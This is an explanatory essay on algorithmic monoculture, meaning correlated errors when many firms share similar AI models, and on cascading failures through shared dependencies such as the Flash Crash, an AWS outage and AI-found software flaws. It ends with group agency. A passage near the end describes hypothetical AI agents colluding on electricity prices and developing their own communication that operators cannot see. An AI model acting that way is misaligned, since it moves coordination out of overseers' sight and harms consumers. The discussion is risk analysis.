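Employers who screen applicants with the same model share its mistakes. Researchers use the term *monoculture* when many actors rely on the same or very similar models, so that they err or react together. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if they all hold the same crop.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between their errors, *r*, which here runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If *n* decisions all vary by the same amount, the variance of their average is

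single variance × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

Suppose 1,000 investors each estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically wrong by $10. If their errors are independent, the variance of their average is 0.001 times a single investor's, and the average is typically wrong by only 32 cents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is about 0.30 times a single investor's, and the average is typically wrong by $5.48. A million investors would do almost no better, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that differs between investors, not the part they share. The average of the 1,000 correlated estimates is about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent ones, and adding investors cannot raise that number above 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation.

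### A better tool and worse hiring

A shared tool can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest remaining candidate on its ranked list. A firm can have its own recruiter draw up the list, with mistakes unrelated to the other firm's, or buy a more accurate list from a vendor that sells the same one to every firm.

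In this invented example, three people apply for a job and only one is a strong applicant. A recruiter ranks the strong applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent. The tool ranks the strong applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant.

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the tool |
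|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the tool | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever the other does, so both buy it. The chance that one of them hires the strong applicant is then 80 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent if both used recruiters. The loss comes from the second hire. When the tool ranks the wrong person first, it ranks the strong applicant second only half the time (20 cases in 40), whereas a recruiter assessing the two remaining applicants afresh would choose the strong one 65 per cent of the time. The chance is highest, at 85.5 per cent, when one firm uses the tool and the other a recruiter, but neither firm wants to be the one using the recruiter.

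Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for recruiters of any given accuracy, there is a more accurate tool with this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate listed first on a ranking must still be better on average than the one listed second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Several standard models of ranking meet both conditions, but in another model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

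The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the shared tool lowered the total quality of the people hired by about 4 per cent, and in one with three firms, it lowered each firm's result from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) has since proved that firms choosing for themselves get at least half of the best possible total. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

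### Rejected by every employer

The harm to one person can be much larger when firms rely on the same model. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects one in ten suitable applicants. If five firms use separate tools with this error rate, and the tools' errors are independent, a suitable applicant to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by every one. If the firms share one tool, the chance is 1 in 10.

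Different language models make overlapping but not identical choices. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models score real CVs, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had picked at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a different model, about 20 per cent received none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75 per cent would have received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figures overstate the harm.

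Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether shared screening excludes more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whichever tools the firms use. A firm that loses its first choice hires the next person on its list, so one rejection need not mean rejection everywhere. They add that discrimination is easier to find when outcomes follow from one ranking than from dozens. Kim and colleagues' simulation of a whole job market supports part of this. With a single model, the people who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Under that model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. A shared model may therefore weaken the incentive to send out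 large numbers of applications.

The objection is less convincing where the number of places is not fixed. A bank can lend to everyone who scores above its threshold. If all banks use the same faulty score, a reliable borrower whom it rates too low gets no loan, and nobody else gets one instead.

### How alike current models are

Using different companies' models helps only if those models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this on the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the first set and 42 per cent in the second, compared with 33 and 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement would occur among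 any test-takers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also add to it, because accurate models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

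Some models' errors coincide much less than others'. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 62 tasks. Most of them drifted on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, which drifted least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. A firm that wants a second model as a safeguard therefore has to compare the two on its own work.

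Models also give similar answers to requests that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

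These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor comparison because they don't share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so a smaller effect remained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

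When the researchers reworded the request to ask for startling imagery, or to tell the model to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

### A market of similar traders

In a market, correlated decisions also move the price that everyone reacts to. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, and compared the remainders. Averaging more models could not bring the variance of the remainder below about half that of a single model, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. More capable models were more alike, whichever company made them, although seven models give only 21 overlapping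 pairs to compare.

Ross and colleagues then replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market. As the models' share grew, the price followed the true value more closely, because the models agreed with each other and were right. In another test, every model read eight comments each round claiming that the published estimate of value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models were trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders. But the comments included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, and each market used only one language model. The test is therefore better evidence of the effect of a shared false source than of the effect of similarity between models.

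### Savings managed by AI

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses the figure of 0.48 in a larger simulation, in which AI agents manage part of the public's savings. Each client's agent runs on one of a few companies' models, forms views about 20 shares and trades on those views. It also checks the client's risk every day. Half of the agents sell when recent price swings exceed the client's limit, and 30 per cent halve the client's holdings after a 15 per cent loss. Their selling lowers prices, which can trigger more selling. Kohli took the underlying returns from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and set trading activity so that the average portfolio turns over about once a year, somewhat more than households' own portfolios do.

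Kohli assumes that 40 per cent of the variation in an agent's views comes from the client's circumstances and 60 per cent from the model. Of the model's part, 48 per cent is common to all companies' models and 52 per cent is shared only by clients of the same company. In September 2026 one company had 80.5 per cent of the world's chatbot use, so the probability that two random clients have the same provider is 0.66. The correlation between their agents' views is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49. Baronchelli warns that a market with millions of traders may behave as if it had only a few, and at this correlation it would behave as if it had about two. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor. Market shares are more even among business customers, which raises the number to 2.7, but even an unlimited number of small providers would raise it only to 3.5.

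Crashes in this market did not become more frequent when more clients shared a provider. Kohli measures synchronised selling by its worst effects, using the five-day fall in the whole market that the agents' trading exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. This fall was 1.4 per cent when agents managed 5 per cent of the market and 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates. The fall did not grow when one AI company was more dominant.

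The models mostly indicate which shares to prefer, so agents that agree buy one company's shares and sell another's. This crowds them into the same shares but takes little money out of the market. They leave the market together when their risk rules respond to the same price swings. This is still monoculture in a broad sense, because all the agents estimate those swings with the same formula, but the formula need not involve AI. In October 1987, funds with $60–90 billion in shares followed similar formulas and sold as the market fell.

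The evidence that concentration causes crowding is weaker than Kohli's summary suggests. Spreading clients evenly over ten AI companies reduced crowding by only about 5 per cent, even when agents acted boldly on their views, because so much of each view is common to all models. When agents acted more boldly, extreme five-day moves in single shares grew from 3.9 to 4.9 per cent, but market-wide selling hardly changed.

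Concentration matters much more when one provider's model goes wrong than when they all do. Kohli fed false bad news to one provider's agents for five days. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider had 80 per cent of clients and by 0.19 per cent when it had 10 per cent. When every provider's agents received the false news, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent, however clients were divided among them.

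Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points, from 39.7 per cent. In the 2008 crash, they made the low slightly shallower because they sold early and began buying again before the bottom.

### Which remedies worked

The next table shows how several remedies changed synchronised selling when agents managed 5 per cent of the market. The last column gives the effect on clients' risk-adjusted annual returns.

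| Remedy | Change in synchronised selling | Change in clients' returns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AI companies of equal size | 0% | +0.03 |
| More personal advice | +6% | +0.41 |
| Random variation added to agents' views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Risk rules with different settings | −52% | −0.02 |
| A cap on agents' trading on heavy days | −35% | 0.00 |
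| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

Making the agents' opinions more varied did not reduce market-wide selling and sometimes increased it, while making their reactions less simultaneous worked well. Varying the agents' settings cut synchronised selling by 65 per cent when all of them reacted to price swings, but had no clear effect when all reacted to losses. Slower trading worked better in that case. The combined remedy reduced selling by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 other sets of assumptions, but did not reliably benefit clients.

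Across 240 simulated markets, an index built from the agents' total trading, the size of price swings and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 per cent of the differences in later synchronised selling. The AI companies' market shares did not help predict it, so a regulator who watched only those shares would miss this risk.

The agents in Kohli's simulation follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out professional investors who might buy at low prices during a fall, or sell ahead of the agents and deepen it. There are hardly any data on real AI-managed trading to check the results against, so the ranking of the remedies can be trusted more than the percentages.

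### What forced diversity would cost

Firms and clients have good reasons to choose what everyone else chooses. In the hiring example, a firm whose competitor uses the tool has a 40 per cent chance of getting the strong applicant if it uses the tool too, and a 38 per cent chance if it doesn't. Ross and colleagues describe the same problem for language models, where each user wants the most capable model but the most capable models are the most alike. Risk rules protect each client who uses them, and the danger arises only when many clients sell at once.

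If a regulator made one of the two firms keep its recruiter, the chance that either firm hired the strong applicant would rise from 80 to 85.5 per cent. But that firm's own chance would fall by 2 percentage points while its competitor's rose by 7.5, so the rule would be unfair without compensation. Banning the tool for both firms would raise the combined chance to 82.5 per cent, but this gain depends on the tool being only slightly better than a recruiter. If the tool ranked the strong applicant first 70 per cent of the time and second 15 per cent, two firms sharing it would have an 85 per cent chance of hiring that applicant, and a ban would lower it.

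Kim and colleagues found evidence of a trade-off between the accuracy of models and the variety of their errors. In their hiring simulation, firms most often hired the applicants with the highest human ratings when each firm used a different company's newest model. These models made more similar errors than a random mix of older and newer ones, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. A rule requiring more variety would have forced some firms to use worse models.

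Agents that use different methods can still make the same errors if they run on the same language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system whose agents apply 21 different methods, and warns that a shared language model could turn them into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several companies alongside conventional programs that use no language model.

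Hedden and Raghavan accept that firms using separate algorithms can together find good candidates whom a single algorithm would miss, and are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate and learn from the result. Their alternative is to average the scores of many algorithms and give every firm the resulting ranking. In principle this can do at least as well as separate algorithms, but they doubt that it is practical. Averaging also removes only the errors that the algorithms do not share, which may be the minority for today's language models. And every firm would depend on one service, so a fault in it would affect them all at once.

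## How failures spread through dependencies

One organisation's failure can cause another to fail if the second depends on something the first supplies, even when the two use different software and make different decisions. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one part of a system to others that depend on it. Firms that share a faulty model go wrong at the same time for the same reason, whereas firms in a cascade fail one after another, and those affected later may not know of the firm where the failure began.

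In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties to explain why some systems are prone to such failures. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that there is so little slack between parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since people usually have days or weeks to sort out a problem, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow argued that systems with both properties, such as nuclear power plants, will have serious accidents from time to time however careful their staff are, and that extra safety devices can increase the danger by adding interactions.

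Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both properties but very few accidents. They credit constant training, overlapping duties and a habit of reporting small errors. These properties are also hard to measure in advance, so people can easily find them in any system that has just failed.

### Five firms and one extra link

In a threshold model, a firm fails once a certain number of its suppliers have failed. Suppose each of five firms can work around the loss of one supplier but has to close if it loses two. A flood closes two neighbouring firms, A and B. The table shows what happens to the other three.

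| Firm | Its suppliers | Suppliers lost | Suppliers lost if C also buys from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 1 | 2 |
| D | B and C | 1 | 2 |
| E | C and D | 0 | 2 |

With the original links, C, D and E all stay open. If C has also started to buy from B, the same flood closes C. D has then lost both its suppliers, so it closes, and E closes too.

The new link does harm because C needs different parts from A and B. If B sold C the same part as A does, C would be short of only one part after the flood and would stay open.

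C may still have a good reason to add the link. Suppose such a flood comes once in a hundred years and closing costs a firm $1 million. The link costs C $10,000 a year on average, and costs D and E another $20,000 between them. If buying from B saves C $15,000 a year, C will add the link, although it costs the three firms a total of $30,000 a year, twice what C saves.

In a large network, the size of a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. This number works like the loop gain of the booksellers' programs. If it is 0.5, one initial failure leads to a total of two on average, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.95 it is twenty. Above one, the cascade can continue until there are no more firms it can reach. An industry can therefore add links for years with little visible effect, then become much more fragile after adding a few more.

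### Two backups with one supplier

Suppose a clinic keeps two backup booking services from different companies, and each is down on 1 per cent of days. If their failures are unrelated, both are down on 0.01 per cent of days, or about one day in 27 years.

But suppose both companies rent computers from the same cloud provider, which causes nine-tenths of each company's failures. Both services are down together on about 0.9 per cent of days, or more than three days a year. The second backup cuts the clinic's risk only from 1 to 0.9 per cent, and a third on the same cloud would hardly reduce it further. Even if the cloud provider caused only a tenth of each company's failures, both services would be down together about eleven times as often as the clinic expected. The clinic's contracts with the two companies might not mention the cloud provider.

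### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints their summary.

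At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an algorithm rather than managing the sale personally or handing it to a broker. The algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

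Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means that many people want to buy, which was not the case that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly and avoid large positions, bought some of the first contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm counted all these trades as volume and sold faster.

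An invented example shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the algorithm sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. The algorithm's sales then settle at

900 / (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute.

If nobody resells, *m* is 1 and the algorithm sells 989 contracts a minute. It sells 1,636 a minute if each contract changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. The loop gain is 0.09*m*, which exceeds one when each contract trades more than eleven times. Sales then grow every minute until the order is complete.

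By 2.45 p.m. the offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level, and the fall in prices had reached the stock market. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets moved to other venues and spread the disruption within minutes. Many firms' trading systems then paused automatically in response to the unusual price movements. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed most of the remaining buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

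The flood of orders also slowed the data that everyone relied on. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) says that for more than five minutes, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 or more seconds late. Buyers looking at those quotes could not tell whether a low price was real.

The recovery began at 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m., when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price rose, even though the algorithm went on selling until 2.51. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

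### Who caused it, and what trading halts can do

People who read the same official report disagreed about the cause. A commentator in WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* was disappointed that regulators traced the crash to a single trade, while Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the sale was a normal hedge and made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it lasted. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that day that he meant to cancel, to mislead others. He pleaded guilty, but the program that placed these orders had stopped a few minutes before the steepest fall, and its effect remains disputed.

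If Sarao's orders were essential, the crash was partly a case of misuse. There is stronger evidence that it came from an interaction, because no single part seems enough to have caused it. The same investment firm had sold as many contracts before without a crash, and high-frequency traders resell contracts every day. None of this required AI, and the selling algorithm followed one fixed rule.

The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide halt that existed in 2010. From June 2010, regulators required a five-minute pause in trading of any share whose price had moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule, blocking any trade too far from the average price of the previous five minutes. Trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 now halts the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four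 times in March 2020.

Trading halts loosen the coupling because they give people time to find out whether a price reflects news or only other programs' reactions. But a halt in some shares can also disrupt trading in funds that hold them. On 24 August 2015, trading paused nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were halted, so they avoided the fund too.

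### The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other businesses. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure that began in its Northern Virginia data centres at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. Customers could not reach DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use.

A program called the Planner regularly drew up a new list of the network addresses where customers could find DynamoDB. Three identical programs called Enactors, working independently, put the newest list into use. That night one Enactor ran far behind. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but the check was out of date by the time it acted, so it replaced a new list with a much older one. Another Enactor, which had finished its own update, was deleting old lists and deleted the one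 that had just come into use. DynamoDB now had no address, and none of the Enactors could repair the record.

Applying a list and deleting old ones are both sensible, and they conflicted only because of unlucky timing. AWS ran three Enactors so that the service would survive if one failed. The outage therefore fits Perrow's warning that safety measures can create new interactions.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2.20 in the afternoon, and longer for some customers.

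| What failed | Recovered (Pacific time) | How the failure reached it |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 2.40 a.m. | Its addresses disappeared |
| Starting new servers | 1.50 p.m. | The system that manages servers needed DynamoDB, and then could not clear its backlog |
| Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers | 2.09 p.m. | New servers came into use before their network connections were ready, so health checks failed and removed working equipment |
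| Call centres that use Amazon Connect | 1.20 p.m. | They needed DynamoDB, and later the load balancers |
| Some Redshift databases | 4.05 a.m. the next day | They needed replacement servers that could not start |

The servers recovered slowly because of a feedback loop. The management system holds a lease on every physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. When DynamoDB returned, so many leases had lapsed that attempts to renew them expired before they could finish, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The company had no established procedure for it, and engineers ended it by limiting new requests and restarting machines.

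The failure also affected customers in other regions. For about an hour and a half, Redshift users anywhere in the world could not run queries with their usual AWS identities, because Redshift in every region looked up user groups in Virginia. Even a company that kept its backup database on another continent had this hidden dependency. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned and was prepared for a particular account system to stop responding. Instead, the system returned incorrect responses that locked customers out.

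The Enactors were conventional programs, not AI, and the first failure was an accident caused by a flaw in their design. Only its spread depended on how separately built services relied on one another. But AI services run on the same kind of infrastructure. A firm that uses models from three companies to avoid shared errors gets little protection from outages if all three rent from the same data centres. AI agents that automatically retry failed tasks could also lengthen a recovery by adding to the queue, though there is no sign that they did so here.

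Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could keep using those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the flaw. It also planned to limit how much equipment a load balancer can remove at once, and how much new work a system accepts when its queue is long. Like trading halts, both limits slow a reaction without anyone having to predict every cause.

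### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, is another shared dependency. Small teams of often unpaid maintainers look after code that runs in many products. AI models can now find security flaws in this code faster than the maintainers can deal with them.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to search important software for flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. These counts come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between early September and early November, total findings rose by 11,813 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose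 by 15.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is a harsh critic of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard counted 629 flaws as patched because it included cases where the maintainers never replied to the report. Even by that count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

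Checking the findings is also slow. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. The new service sends unreviewed findings directly to projects that ask for them, and the maintainers check them.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the seven-person security team for curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, received three or four reports a week. In a weekly update of 24 October 2026, he counted about ten a day over several days.

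Delays in queues of this kind rise sharply as the workload nears capacity. Suppose a team can handle 20 reports a week on average, and reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. In the standard model of a queue, the average report is resolved after 1/(20 − weekly arrivals) weeks. At 10 reports a week that is less than a day. At 18 it is half a week, at 19 a whole week, and at 20 or more the backlog keeps growing. Going from 18 to 19 reports a week therefore doubles the average delay, including for any report of a dangerous flaw, but the person who sends the extra report sees it only as one more useful report.

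In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that 5 were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 identified real problems, a good record, but no user had ever encountered most of them. Accurate reports create more work than bad ones in one respect, because maintainers cannot just discard them.

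Fixing a flaw can also bring in more reports. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) writes that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" looks for similar mistakes and gaps in the fixes. His team now handles all but the most serious flaws in public so more people can help. He admits this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

AI could in principle clear the backlog as well as create it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious and complex flaws. Few of the fixes closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Six hard cases are weak evidence about routine ones, and newer models have come out since. For curl, a few of the scanner's suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but most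 of the flaws still needed human work.

The size of the backlog also makes the danger look greater than it is. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The more likely harm is that maintainers become exhausted or miss the one report that matters. Fixing a flaw is a lasting gain, so the pressure on maintainers could ease once models have checked the old code.

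### The PHP emergency

People who find a serious flaw usually report it privately and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing it, which gives maintainers time to prepare a fix. AI shortens the time a flaw stays secret, because if one model can find it, another can too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for cutting the company's waiting period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company acknowledges that the shorter wait may put more pressure on maintainers. It exempts findings that no person has reviewed and allows more time for flaws that cannot be fixed so fast.

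In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language that many websites run on, became public earlier than planned. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that nearly 70 per cent of websites needed an urgent PHP update. The flaws let an attacker take full control of a server, and every version from the past decade had at least one of them. *PHP problems* (Combs, 2026) notes that OpenAI says it helped researchers find the problem.

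The PHP team released its fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that methods of attack had leaked before then, and Amazon later found an attempted attack dating from 17 October. Until they could install the fixes, websites had to choose between risking a takeover and shutting visitors out. Government sites in Europe and elsewhere went offline, and TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* also lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive. Even maintainers of other software lost time. Stenberg, who maintains curl, had to update PHP on his own blog in the week when curl's reports were piling up.

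The feared mass attacks had not come by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks does not settle the question, because quick updates and closed websites may have prevented them. Much of the visible disruption came from precautions. Thousands of site owners made the same reasonable decision within hours because they all depended on one programming language.

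### From one sector to another

A cascade does the most damage when it spreads from one sector to another whose staff know little about where it began. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) look for ways this could happen in systems of AI agents. They call a risk systemic if it could harm a large part of society. To find examples, they collected cases from earlier research and built two detailed scenarios, one about an electricity grid run by AI agents and one about social welfare. These hypothetical scenarios show what might happen but not how likely it is.

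| Path | Status |
|---|---|
| From futures to shares, through traders who work in both markets | Observed in 2010 |
| From a database's address list to call centres and to customers in other regions | Observed in 2025, without AI |
| From flaws in a programming language to government and reference websites, through precautionary closures | Observed in 2026, after AI-assisted discovery |
| From a mistake in a grid run by AI to a widespread blackout | Hypothetical |
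| From energy-trading agents that copy or collude with one another to unstable or inflated electricity prices | Hypothetical, with experimental support for collusion in other markets |
| From agents that handle welfare to an unplanned system of scoring citizens | Hypothetical |

In each of the observed cases, somebody could have listed the crucial link beforehand. AWS's engineers could have found that Redshift sent requests to Virginia from every region, and website owners can find out whether their site runs on PHP. Such lists are possible, though they are tedious to make and quickly go out of date. In part of the grid scenario, however, the agents develop their own way of communicating. Such a link would not appear in any contract or diagram, so operators would have to find it by watching how the agents behave together.

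## When many actors together behave like one agent

AI agents that develop their own way of communicating might also come to pursue together a goal that nobody gave any of them. People already describe human groups as if they had minds, saying that a firm wants profit or that the market is nervous. The first statement may be literally true, while the second is shorthand for what many traders are doing. This difference matters in practice because people can bargain with an agent, deter it or hold it responsible, but cannot do any of these things to a price.

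In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) gives three conditions that any agent must meet. It must have beliefs, or states that represent how things are; goals, or states that represent how it would like things to be; and the ability to act on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. None of the conditions requires a brain or consciousness, so a company can meet them. The people on a street at a given moment do not form an agent. In List's view, workers on strike act together but do not form an agent either, because each worker still decides individually.

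List argues that group agency is real. Economics explains what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and some theories of international relations do the same for states. He says we should provisionally accept that something exists if the best available theory cannot do without it. A group's view can also differ from its members' views in ways that make it hard to explain a firm by what each manager believed and did, though a sceptic might say that a full account of this kind would explain the firm just as well.

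### A view that most members reject

*Paradoxes*, an introduction to the theory of group judgments, describes a panel of experts voting on three linked propositions about the climate. The first is that carbon dioxide emissions are above a certain threshold. The second is that if emissions are above that threshold, temperatures will rise by at least 2°C within two decades. The third is that temperatures will rise by at least that much in that time.

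| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, temperatures will rise | Temperatures will rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel contradicts itself even though each expert is consistent. It accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a combination that no expert holds. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and it need not be rare. There are four consistent ways to answer the three questions, and if three experts each chose one at random, the panel would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible combinations.

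A panel that has to act on its views must remove the contradiction. It can vote only on the two premises and derive the conclusion, but then it officially expects a rise that two of its three members do not expect. Or it can vote only on the conclusion, but then it rejects the conclusion even though a majority accepts each of the two premises that together imply it.

A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. Suppose a company's three directors agree to launch a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and each director doubts a different one of these. If the board votes on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one and the product is launched, though all three directors would have voted against launching it.

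Better voting rules cannot fully remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss a theorem they had proved two years earlier. It shows that a procedure will sometimes produce contradictory or incomplete judgments if it accepts any consistent views from the members, counts all members equally, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. Groups usually avoid this by dropping the last requirement and letting their view on one question depend on their answers to others. Nobody can then work out the group's view on a question just by asking members about it. List therefore treats an organised company as an agent distinct from the people in it.

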